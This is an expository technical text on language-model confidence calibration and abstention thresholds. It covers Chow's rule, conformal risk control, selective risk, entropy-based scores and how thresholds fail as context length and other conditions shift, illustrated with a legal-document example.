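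Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, outside the original conversation, and asked it to look for flaws and give a new confidence rating. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Developers would have to test this method on each model before relying on it.

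### What confidence responds to

In most of these results, confidence seems to depend much more on how much support the context offers for the current answer than on how well the model has processed that context. A persuasive user adds arguments for a wrong answer, and a long chain of reasoning adds text that supports its own conclusion. An agent's confidence rises when it finds a promising search result and falls when a run ends without a good lead.

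The Shakespeare experiment doesn't fit, because confidence rose even though the plays didn't support any answer. The unfamiliar context may be the cause, as Rodionov and colleagues suggest. Their fine-tuning result is consistent with unfamiliarity affecting the length of the reasoning, but they did not measure whether fine-tuning also corrected the confidence ratings.

In many tests, models report nearly the same confidence whatever the conditions. Mei and colleagues tested four models on five sets of questions and found that expected calibration error rose almost in step with the fall in accuracy. The correlation was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four. A model that reports about 90% confidence on every question would produce this pattern. If its accuracy on the lawyer's questions fell from 85% on short contracts to 65% on long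 files, its calibration error would rise from 5 points to 25 while its confidence stayed the same.

The results fit none of the main views completely. Confidence did not fall when the plays were added, as it should have if models used a signal of their own unreliability. An agent's final rating was its most informative, which should not have happened if a long context always impaired the judge. The agents' results fit best with relying on an outside rule, since their final confidence was far too high but still ranked the runs well.

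### The missing measurement

None of the studies described here plots ECE against input length. Zeng and colleagues come closest, plotting it against the length of the model's own reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues varied the input but didn't compute ECE. Zhang and colleagues computed it for each turn, but they varied the user's pressure rather than the input length. Hu and colleagues report no measurements and base their argument about long conversations on other people's work.

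The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take 500 questions with known answers, place each answer in files of 5,000, 20,000, 80,000 and 200,000 tokens, record the model's answer and confidence each time, and compute the ECE and AUROC at each length. Suppose accuracy fell from 90% to 70% while average confidence stayed at 92%. Recalibrating on long files could correct this overconfidence if the AUROC stayed at 0.80, but would help little if it dropped to 0.55.

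Model developers could publish such figures, but they have largely stopped reporting calibration. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report included calibration curves. Hu and colleagues checked nearly 30 later reports for major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and others, and found no calibration metrics in any of them, though some give accuracy on factual benchmarks such as SimpleQA. Their list, published in November 2026, ends with GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

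## How Chow's rule and conformal methods decide when not to answer

A confidence score affects what the lawyer sees only if someone sets a cut-off below which the software withholds its answer. Chow's rule, from the 1950s, sets this cut-off by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of not answering. Conformal methods instead start with a limit on errors and use questions with known answers to find a cut-off that keeps errors within that limit.

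### Chow's rule

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) works out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character rather than name it. Bad printing or noise in the device could make characters hard to recognise.

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention d. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p, while abstaining always costs d. The system should therefore answer only when

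1 − p ≤ d, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − d

Suppose a wrong notice period costs the lawyer's firm $1,000 on average, and paying someone to find the clause by hand costs $200. Then d is 0.2, and the software should show an answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the cut-off the probability falls. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the estimate has to be accurate only around the cut-off.

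On the 300-page file, the model gave "thirty days" a confidence of 0.85. If that confidence is accurate, the expected cost of answering is $150, so the model should answer under the rule. But if answers with that confidence are right only 60% of the time in files this long, the expected cost is $400, twice the cost of abstaining.

Chow's rule is optimal only if p is the true probability of being right given everything in the context, including its length. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe Chow's papers as dealing with the case where the underlying probabilities are fully known. For a language model, they never are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold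 for each class of input. The firm could similarly use one cut-off for short contracts and another for long files.

Good calibration isn't enough to make the rule optimal. Suppose half the firm's questions are about short contracts, where the model is right 95% of the time, and half are about long files, where it is right 65% of the time. A model that always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated across these questions. With the cut-off at 80%, the software shows every answer, at an average cost of $200 per question. If the model instead reported 95% on short contracts and 65% on long files, the software would answer the questions about contracts and abstain on the rest, and the average cost would fall to $125.

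In 1970 Chow also worked out how quickly errors fall as a system abstains more. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve plotting errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. When the system raises its cut-off slightly, the answers it newly withholds are those at the cut-off. If 40% of those are wrong, withholding 100 of them prevents 40 errors. Once the cut-off is so strict that only 5% are wrong, withholding another 100 prevents 5, so each further error avoided requires more abstentions than the last.

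The rule needs a figure for d, and many users don't have one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that penalties are hard to set when errors and rejections are measured in different units. A firm may not know how much a misread contract damages its reputation, but it may well know that it won't accept more than one wrong answer in twenty. It can then look for the cut-off that allows the most answers within that limit.

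### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe any such cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage = answers given / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the trade-off between risk and coverage, which researchers usually plot as a risk-coverage curve. This table's first and last rows come from the earlier example of the firm's 200 marked questions about long files, and the middle row is an assumed result for a looser cut-off.

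| Cut-off | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 80 | 4 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.94 | 140 | 35 | 70% | 25% |
| None | 200 | 80 | 100% | 40% |

If the score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the software could show all 120 right answers and no wrong ones, which is 60% coverage at zero risk. If the score were random, the curve would be flat, and about 40% of the answers shown would be wrong at any cut-off.

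Guaranteeing zero errors is usually unrealistic. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for some data, any method with this guarantee must reject everything, even when the classifiers are simple ones that separate two groups with a straight line or plane. They assumed ideal conditions in which a perfect classifier exists, so the guarantee is unlikely to be more practical for a language model reading a messy deal file.

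*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the idea to networks that label photographs. The method takes a score, a target error rate and a set of labelled examples. It then searches for the cut-off that gives the highest coverage while meeting the target with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the network's five best guesses at most 2% of the time, while the network still answered for almost 60% of the photographs.

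The method needs only a score that ranks the answers, but the choice of score greatly affects the error rate. In a test where the network had one guess per photograph and answered for 60% of the photographs, using the probability of its top label as the score gave an error rate of 10%. The error rate was over 20% with a score based on how much the network's output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

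### The conformal algorithm

For abstention, the basic conformal procedure is short and assumes nothing about how the model works.

1. Collect n questions like those the system will face, with known answers. Run the model on each one, and record its confidence score and whether its answer was wrong.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that score at or above it. Call this count W.
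3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (W + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than α, the error limit.
4. Answer a new question only if its score is at or above that threshold.

Step 3 picks the lowest threshold because that threshold lets through the most answers. With 999 marked questions and a limit of 5%, the condition is (W + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.05, so W can be at most 49. The software therefore lowers the threshold until one more step would let through a fiftieth wrong answer.

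The extra 1 stands for the new question. If the firm could mark the new answer too, it could set the threshold so that at most 50 of the 1,000 answers were both wrong and accepted. If the new question is exchangeable with the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of those 50 is at most 5%. Because the new answer hasn't been marked, the calculation counts it as an error, which can only make the threshold stricter. If the firm calibrates on short contracts and then asks about long files, the questions are no longer exchangeable and the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

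The extra 1 also means the software needs a minimum number of marked questions. With a 5% limit, even if it accepts no wrong answers, 1 / (n + 1) is within the limit only if n is at least 19. With fewer marked questions, the software has to withhold every answer.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the firm might have drawn, but its 999 questions could be unusually easy. To be 95% sure that the limit holds for the set it has, the firm must leave a wider margin. An exact binomial calculation would allow 38 wrong answers instead of 49. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler but looser formula, would allow only 11.

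### What the limit applies to

The 5% in this procedure is the chance that the system both answers a question and gets it wrong, as a share of all the questions asked. It isn't the error rate among the answers given, which can be higher while the guarantee still holds. If 400 of the 999 answers pass the threshold and 49 of them are wrong, about 12% of the answers the lawyer sees are wrong. With a worse score, only 98 answers might pass before the number of wrong ones reached 49, and half of the answers the lawyer saw would be wrong.

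Dividing the limit by the coverage gives the approximate share of the answers shown that can be wrong. With a limit of 5% of all questions and 40% coverage, that share is about 12.5%.

Conformal methods limit the less useful quantity, the number of wrong answers shown, because the standard proof requires a quantity that never increases as the threshold rises. The error rate among the answers shown can go up as well as down, for instance if the most confident answers are wrong more often than the rest.

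Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used this procedure to decide when Gemini Pro should say "I don't know". They had the model generate one answer in its most predictable mode, then ten more with some randomness. They used Gemini to judge how many of the ten matched the first, and took that count as the confidence score. They compared this score with the probability the model had assigned to the words of its first answer.

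One of their two tests used puzzles about time, such as working out when Jennifer could have gone to the library from where people saw her during the day. The limit on wrong answers was 10% of all questions. With 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on 11.2% of new questions and answered 6.5% wrongly when it used the match count. When it used word probabilities, it abstained on 21.9% and answered 8.4% wrongly.

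Both methods met the 10% limit, but of the answers given, about 7.3% were wrong with the match count and 10.8% with word probabilities. A reader who took "10%" to mean that at most one in ten of the answers given would be wrong would have been slightly misled in the second case.

Word probabilities did badly here partly because the answers were often long, and the probability of a whole answer shrinks with every word whether or not the answer is right. On trivia questions, which have short answers, the two scores performed about equally well.

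Small calibration sets led to more abstention. With only 15 questions, the 10% limit allows no wrong answers above the threshold, and the match-count system abstained 58% of the time on average.

A guarantee also depends on how accurately the answers are marked. Gemini compared each long answer with the reference answer, and the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand. They concluded that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. A 10% limit on the errors Gemini recognised might therefore allow an actual error rate of up to 15%.

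### Limiting the errors among the answers given

Several methods from 2026 limit the error rate that matters to the lawyer, which is the share of displayed answers that are wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that because users can see whether the system has answered, a useful guarantee should cover the cases where it does.

Their method gives two guarantees. The user first chooses k, the share of questions that the system should answer. The participation guarantee then says that the chance of answering a new question is at least k and less than k + 1/(n + 1). The conditional correctness guarantee gives a minimum for the share of those answers that are right. In slightly simplified notation:

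share right ≥ r × (c / n) / (k + 1/(n + 1))

Here c is the number of the n calibration questions that the model got right, and r is roughly the share of those right answers that pass the cut-off. Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the firm asks for 40% coverage. If 380 of the 600 right answers pass, r is about 0.632, and the guaranteed share is

0.632 × 0.6 / 0.401 ≈ 0.946

The coverage and the model's accuracy are fixed at this point, so only a score that puts more of the correct answers above the cut-off can raise the guaranteed share.

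The second guarantee is weaker than it looks. Unlike the participation guarantee, it relies on c/n being the model's true accuracy, when c/n is only an estimate. With 200 marked questions and a measured accuracy of 60%, the true accuracy could easily be 54% or 66%.

Xu and colleagues also designed a new confidence score, based on the processing blocks between a model's attention steps, which add information the model learned in training. The researchers measured how much these blocks contributed, how far they changed the direction of the model's internal state, and whether the resulting state resembled the model's state on questions it usually gets right. They trained a small program to turn these measurements into the score.

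Across six datasets of questions about facts, science, common sense and school maths, the answers that passed were right 75.0% of the time on average. With Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, the new score's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. The new score had an advantage because it was trained on marked answers and most of the other scores were not. Its design also suits questions that a model answers from memory. Xu and colleagues did not test tasks like reading a clause on page 150, which depends more on attention.

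*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) lets the user set a limit on the error rate among the answers given. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the answers that pass and the errors among them, then calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It chooses the loosest threshold at which this upper bound is within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the limit can't be met.

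When few answers pass, the upper bound is far above the observed error rate. In the firm's example, 4 of the 80 answers above 0.97 were wrong, which is exactly 5%. But with the exact binomial bound, the firm can be 90% sure only that the true error rate is below about 9.7%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 17%. Even with no errors, the firm would need 45 passing answers to support a 5% limit with 90% confidence.

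Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their score was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. They split the questions into calibration and test halves in 100 ways. These are the results for six of the models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, with a 5% target and the exact bound.

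| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Target unattainable, out of 100 splits | Questions answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 0 | 66.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 0 | 57.2% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | about 24% | 34 | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 0 | 39.1% | 4.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 86 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.0% | 100 | – | – |

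Vicuna 13B exceeded the target on average in the 14 splits where the method found a threshold, probably because its most confident calibration answers in those splits happened to be unusually good. The guarantee allows for some splits like these, because it applies across all splits, including those where the system answers nothing. But a firm that recalibrates until it gets a threshold would be selecting for such splits.

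The experiments also used a looser procedure than the main proof. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by chance, so the proof requires more certainty at each threshold. Dong and Shinnou dropped that correction in their experiments, on the grounds that the error rate changes fairly steadily with the threshold.

They also marked answers leniently on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers. An answer counted as right if software rated its similarity to the reference at 0.6 or higher. "The notice period is thirty days" and "The notice period is sixty days" are very similar sentences, so a firm that marked its calibration answers this way might get a guarantee that is valid for similarity to the reference but not for correctness.

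*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gets around the awkward behaviour of the error rate by rewriting it. Saying that at most 5% of the answers given are wrong is the same as saying that

wrong answers given − 0.05 × answers given ≤ 0

For the firm's 80 answers, this is 4 − 0.05 × 80 = 0, which is on the limit. An expression without division is easier to fit into the conformal framework. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, treats the quality of the score and the reliability of the chosen threshold separately. More calibration data can make a threshold more reliable, but it won't improve a score that ranks answers badly.

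### Why entropy alone makes a poor score

Entropy is a popular score because it needs no marked answers. To compute semantic entropy, the software asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers are "thirty days" and three are "sixty days", H is about 0.61. If all ten agree, H is 0, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

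Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, call wrong answers on which the samples agree "confidently wrong". In their plot of Qwen3 4B's answers to trivia questions, a large share had almost zero entropy, and these included both right and wrong answers.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 75 of those are wrong. Even the strictest cut-off that lets any answers through must include all 500, so the error rate can't go below 15%. Phillips and colleagues call this a risk floor. They found one with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where entropy-based scores couldn't bring the error rate below 15% without withholding nearly every answer. When they set the cut-off to target a lower error rate, the actual rate stayed well above the target.

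The remedy was to add a probe of the model's activity on the question. The probe gave different scores to answers with identical entropy, and it often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Neither score was better for every model. On trivia questions, entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 and the probe 0.813 for Llama 3.2 3B, while entropy had 0.844 and the probe 0.888 for Qwen3 4B. Combining the two scores helped because they agreed only moderately.

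The combination lowered the risk floor and generally improved the trade-off between risk and coverage and the accuracy of the cut-offs. The clearest exception was a set of hard medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably make the cut-offs more accurate. Phillips and colleagues think a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is rarely right. If so, the probe may be least useful to the lawyer on inputs the model usually gets wrong, which is where it is most needed.

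All of these tests used short questions and models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a long file, another supplier's clause could lead the model to give the same wrong answer, "thirty days", all ten times. A probe might still detect the error, but only if the firm has trained it on answers from such files that were marked right or wrong.

### What a guarantee costs

A strict guarantee can require a great deal of abstention even with a perfect score. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything and α the highest error rate allowed among the answers given. If μ is higher than α, then

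share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

To see why, suppose the system withholds a share w of the questions. The answers it gives can be wrong on at most α(1 − w) of all questions, and the withheld answers can add at most w, if all of them are wrong. Every error is in one of these two groups, so μ ≤ α(1 − w) + w, and rearranging gives the minimum.

With 40% errors on long files and a 5% limit, the software would have to withhold at least 0.35 / 0.95, or about 37%, of its answers, even if it could rank them perfectly. That is 74 of the firm's 200 answers. With the score from the example, it withholds 120, and the other 46 are due to imperfect ranking. If the score were no better than chance, 40% of the answers would be wrong at every cut-off, and the software would have to withhold all 200 to meet the limit.

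The same formula shows how much ranking mattered in Dong and Shinnou's results. With perfect ranking, Qwen2.5 3B could have answered up to 80% of the questions at a 5% error rate, and Llama 3.1 8B up to 77%. In practice, Llama answered 39% and Qwen 18%, and for Qwen the method often found no threshold. Qwen made fewer errors overall, but semantic entropy was evidently less reliable at identifying them than at identifying Llama's.

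Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, with tasks such as finding names in text, extracting data and answering questions. The models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The tests covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error target, with targets of 20% or less. Three statistical methods of increasing power certified a cut-off for 51, 72 and 80 of these combinations. In the main run, no certified cut-off led to an error rate above its target on new data.

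Most of the failures were unavoidable or nearly so. On a set of real search queries, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so they would have had to withhold at least 78% of their answers to meet a 10% error limit. Data extraction had a 3% error rate and needed no abstention. Even with a 40% limit, a cut-off was possible in only 13% of the question-answering cases.

Agreement between repeated answers was the best score on seven of the eight datasets. Its AUROC was 0.82 on trivia but only 0.60 on science and maths questions. Semantic entropy performed little better than chance on most tasks, but Kotte attributes this to a shortcut in his version, which treated two answers as the same only if their wording matched exactly. Combining several scores raised the AUROC by an average of 0.004 and allowed no cut-offs beyond those the best single score already allowed.

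In the earlier exclusivity-clause example, every "no" from a 300-page file had the same 71% chance of being right. To keep the error rate for these answers to at most 5%, the software would have to withhold all of them, including the 71% that are right.

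## Whether an abstention threshold survives a change in context length

An abstention threshold that keeps errors within a limit on short contracts may fail on 300-page files. It works only as long as answers at a given confidence level are wrong about as often as they were when the threshold was set, and longer inputs can change that error rate. Statisticians have several remedies for this kind of change, but nearly all require answers on long inputs that have already been marked right or wrong.

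### An invented example

Suppose the lawyer's firm sets its threshold on questions about documents of 8,000 tokens, and allows wrong answers to at most 5% of all questions. (All the numbers in this example are made up.) The software answers 70% of the questions and 93% of those answers are right, so the share of all questions that get a wrong answer is

0.70 × 0.07 = 4.9%

The firm then uses the same threshold on files of 128,000 tokens. The model's confidence scores are spread out exactly as before, but only 80% of the answers above the threshold are right. The share becomes

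0.70 × 0.20 = 14%

This is nearly three times the limit, but nothing signals a problem because the software still answers 70% of the questions and its average confidence hasn't changed. If confidence had fallen along with accuracy, the software might have answered only 45% of the questions, and somebody would have asked why. Confidence could plausibly stay level, since Qwen3-32B's even rose slightly when irrelevant text filled its context.

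The example violates the assumption of exchangeability, which Dong and Shinnou state for pairs of a confidence score and a record of whether the answer was wrong. The scores alone still look exchangeable, but the pairs don't, because answers scored 0.90 are now wrong more often. Software that monitors only the scores can't detect this, however many it collects, so someone has to check whether answers are right.

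### Thresholds that researchers have moved

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a threshold by changing the wording of the prompt rather than the context length. They set the threshold for Qwen3 4B on school science questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among the answers given. The error rate was 7.3% with the original prompt and rose to 20.3% at the same threshold when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. Setting a new threshold with the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36.0% of the questions instead of 67.4%.

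A firm would have had some warning in that case, because the share of questions answered had dropped from 86.9% to 67.4% before anyone reset the threshold. A prompt in formal academic language did almost no harm, with an error rate of 7.8%, so it is hard to predict which changes matter.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the model and the questions the same. They changed only the numerical precision of the model's calculations and its temperature, which controls how concentrated its probabilities are. They used the original form of conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. On hard multiple-choice questions, the sets from eight small models included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the models ran with the settings used for calibration,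 but only 63.9% of the time on average when the settings differed.

The same mismatch did severe damage in some combinations of model and dataset and made the sets more cautious than necessary in others, so a firm can't protect itself with a standard safety margin. If the firm switches to a lower-precision version of its model to fit long files into memory, it might also be changing precision and context length at the same time.

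*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closest to testing the lawyer's problem. It set thresholds on clean prompts and then applied them to prompts with corrupted contexts, where the model should abstain. On questions about passages, a system using a rule based on several adapted copies of a model answered only 3.6% to 7.6% of the corrupted prompts. With semantic entropy, the system still answered most of them, and no threshold reduced the share answered to the level the comparison required. Phillips and colleagues found a similar problem on ordinary questions, where there was a risk floor.

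Resetting the threshold can restore a guarantee but leave more answers empty. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied software that splits an answer into separate claims and deletes those that score below a threshold. When they replaced a quarter of the claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, a threshold set on answers with fewer false claims no longer met its target. Resetting the threshold on answers with the same share of false claims met the target again, but the software then deleted every claim in many more of the answers. The usual measure counts an empty answer as factual, so the software can meet its target without answering the user's question.

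None of these studies varied the length of the context, and there may be no published test of a conformal method for language models that varies it. The studies make the invented example plausible, but the firm can't use them to estimate how large the damage would be at 128,000 tokens.

### Weighting the old cases

If the new questions differ from the calibration questions in a known way, the firm can try to correct for it by giving more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked out how to do this. The weight of a case x is

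w(x) = how common x is among new questions / how common x is among calibration questions

and its share of the total is

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x_new))

The new question's share serves the same purpose as the extra 1 in the basic conformal algorithm. The method reduces to that algorithm when all the weights are equal.

Researchers tested weighted prediction intervals on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. The intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. After the researchers changed the mix of test cases, ordinary intervals contained it only 82.2% of the time and weighted ones 90.8%. The researchers knew the exact weights because they had created the change themselves.

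Reweighting the calibration data works only if the relation between a case and its outcome stays the same and every kind of case that comes up in use could have appeared in the calibration data. The lawyer's firm can meet either condition but not both. If it describes each question by the whole prompt, the first condition holds, because the same model given the same prompt is right just as often as before. But a 128,000-token prompt could not have appeared among the 8,000-token calibration prompts, so calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. If the firm describes each question only by its confidence score, the second condition holds, because the old and new scores overlap completely, but the first fails, because the same score no longer corresponds to the same accuracy. In the example every weight is then 1, so the threshold doesn't move and 14% of the questions still get wrong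 answers.

A few long prompts in the calibration set make the weights defined but not very useful. Suppose the firm has marked 990 short questions and 10 long ones, and half of its new questions will be long. Each long case gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.01 = 50, and each short one about 0.505. Tibshirani and colleagues give a common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted cases such a set is worth:

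(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / 25,253 ≈ 40

The 1,000 marked answers provide about as much information as 40 equally weighted ones. When the next question is long, its share of the total weight is 50 / 1,050, or 4.8%, which uses up almost all of the 5% limit. One wrong answer above the threshold on a long question would then exceed the limit. If all the new questions were long, the share would be 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%, and the software would have to withhold every answer.

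The firm could estimate the weights from its many unmarked files, but that makes a guarantee much harder to get. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, looked for thresholds that keep errors under a limit while letting the model answer a minimum share of questions. Across 1,024 simulated settings, their method could certify a threshold in 583 when given the exact weights and in 8 when it had to estimate them. None of the certified thresholds violated its guarantee. They also proved that if only an upper bound on the weights is known, no method can work for every such shift, however much data it has. In a test that moved from questions about Wikipedia passages to questions about news articles, the method did not certify any threshold. That result would be useful to the firm, because it would learn that it has no guarantee before relying on one.

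### How far a guarantee can slip

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, asked how much of a conformal guarantee survives when exchangeability fails. Their bound is

shortfall ≤ Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ)

The shortfall is the gap between the promised and the actual probability of being right. Each wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the data before and after calibration case i and the new case swap places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

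For whole prompts of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, t is 1. The bound then allows a shortfall of almost 100 percentage points, which says nothing. A stronger version of the bound looks only at the scores that the method uses, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to limits on errors, which is what an abstention rule needs. In the invented example, suppose errors become more common at every confidence level above the threshold and nothing changes below it. Then

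t = 0.70 × 0.13 = 0.091

and dᵢ is at most 2 × 0.091 − 0.091², or about 0.174. With equal weights, the 5% limit becomes a limit of about 22%. The actual figure of 14% is within it, so the bound is correct but loose.

The firm couldn't have calculated 0.091 without knowing how often the model is wrong on long files. If it had marked enough long answers to find out, it could have used them to set a new threshold. The bound is more useful for gradual change, where the weights can favour recent cases. Barber and colleagues tried this on Australian electricity data. Over one long stretch, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target, while the coverage of the weighted ones stayed close to it.

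If the firm's files grew by a few pages each month, weights like these could keep its threshold roughly up to date. But if the firm jumps from contracts to deal files, it has no recent cases to give more weight to. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, also covers localized methods, which give more weight to calibration cases close to the new one. These methods also need some cases near 128,000 tokens.

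The fixed weights have one advantage over those of Tibshirani and colleagues. If nothing has changed after all, the full guarantee still holds.

### A threshold for each length

The most direct remedy is to sort prompts into length bands and set a separate threshold for each. Grouping by length is convenient because software can count tokens exactly before the model answers. Each band then needs at least 19 marked cases for a 5% limit, so four bands need at least 76.

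Nineteen cases allow only a crude check, which the threshold passes if it excludes every wrong answer among them. In the invented example, the old threshold lets through wrong answers to 14% of long questions, so the chance that it lets through none in 19 is 0.86¹⁹, or about 6%. A firm that marked 19 long answers would therefore have about a 94% chance of discovering that its threshold was too low. But a threshold with an error share of 4.9% would also fail the check about 60% of the time.

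Limiting the error rate among the answers shown takes more work. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of them are wrong, the firm needs at least 59 answers above the threshold, all of them right. To be 95% confident about all four bands at once, it needs 86 per band under the usual correction. Finding a clause by hand costs $200, so 86 cases cost $17,200. If even one of the 86 answers is wrong, the firm has to mark more cases or raise the threshold.

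Salem and colleagues measured how quickly labeled examples help when an abstention threshold is moved to a new set of questions. They moved Llama 3.1 8B from hard academic questions to school science questions, with errors limited to 10% of the answers given.

| Marked cases from the new set | Questions answered, new cases only | Questions answered, old and new cases pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
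| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

Pooling old and new cases helped only when new cases were very scarce. With 100 or more new cases, the old data hurt performance, because it came from harder questions and kept the threshold too strict. For a firm that moves from short contracts to long files, the old data would make the threshold too lenient, which is more dangerous. So the firm shouldn't add short cases to make up for having few long ones.

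The same researchers also tested what happens when only the mix of questions changes. They set one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen3 4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of the trials and Llama in 32%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded the limit in any trial. Gemma 3 4B improved only from 15% to 11%, because its confidence ranked answers too poorly. A firm that calibrates on a mixture of short and long files would face the same problem in any month with a larger share of long files.

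With separate thresholds, a model may answer a much smaller share of questions. When Salem and colleagues required the limit to hold for every group at once, that share fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama.

Files within a band also vary in length. A threshold for the band from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens is safe only if the calibration files have the same mix of lengths as the new ones. If most of the calibration files are near 64,000 tokens, the threshold will be too low for the longest files. Narrower bands reduce this problem but need more marked answers.

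A simpler option is to calibrate a threshold for each length band and apply the strictest one everywhere, as Doula and Mühlhäuser do for model settings. The firm wouldn't have to decide which band a prompt belongs to, but it would still need marked answers from each band, and the software would withhold many good answers about short contracts.

Rescaling the model's confidence wouldn't avoid that work either. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen on marked examples, before turning them into probabilities. Jin, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) that a temperature fitted on one dataset often doesn't suit another. There is little reason to expect one fitted on short contracts to suit long files.

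### Learning from mistakes in use

The firm could also let the threshold adjust itself as the lawyer uses the software. Gibbs and Candès describe a simple way to do this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). For abstention, the software would keep a working error limit a, choose its threshold from that limit, and update it after each question:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here α is the real limit, eₜ is 1 if the software showed a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a wrong answer lowers the working limit by 0.0095, and any other outcome raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out on average when one question in twenty gets a wrong answer.

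This doesn't need exchangeability. If the working limit starts at 0.05 and the software withholds every answer whenever the limit reaches zero, adding up the updates shows that the number of wrong answers is at most 5% of the number of questions, plus about six. Over 1,000 questions, that is at most 55 wrong answers, however the files change.

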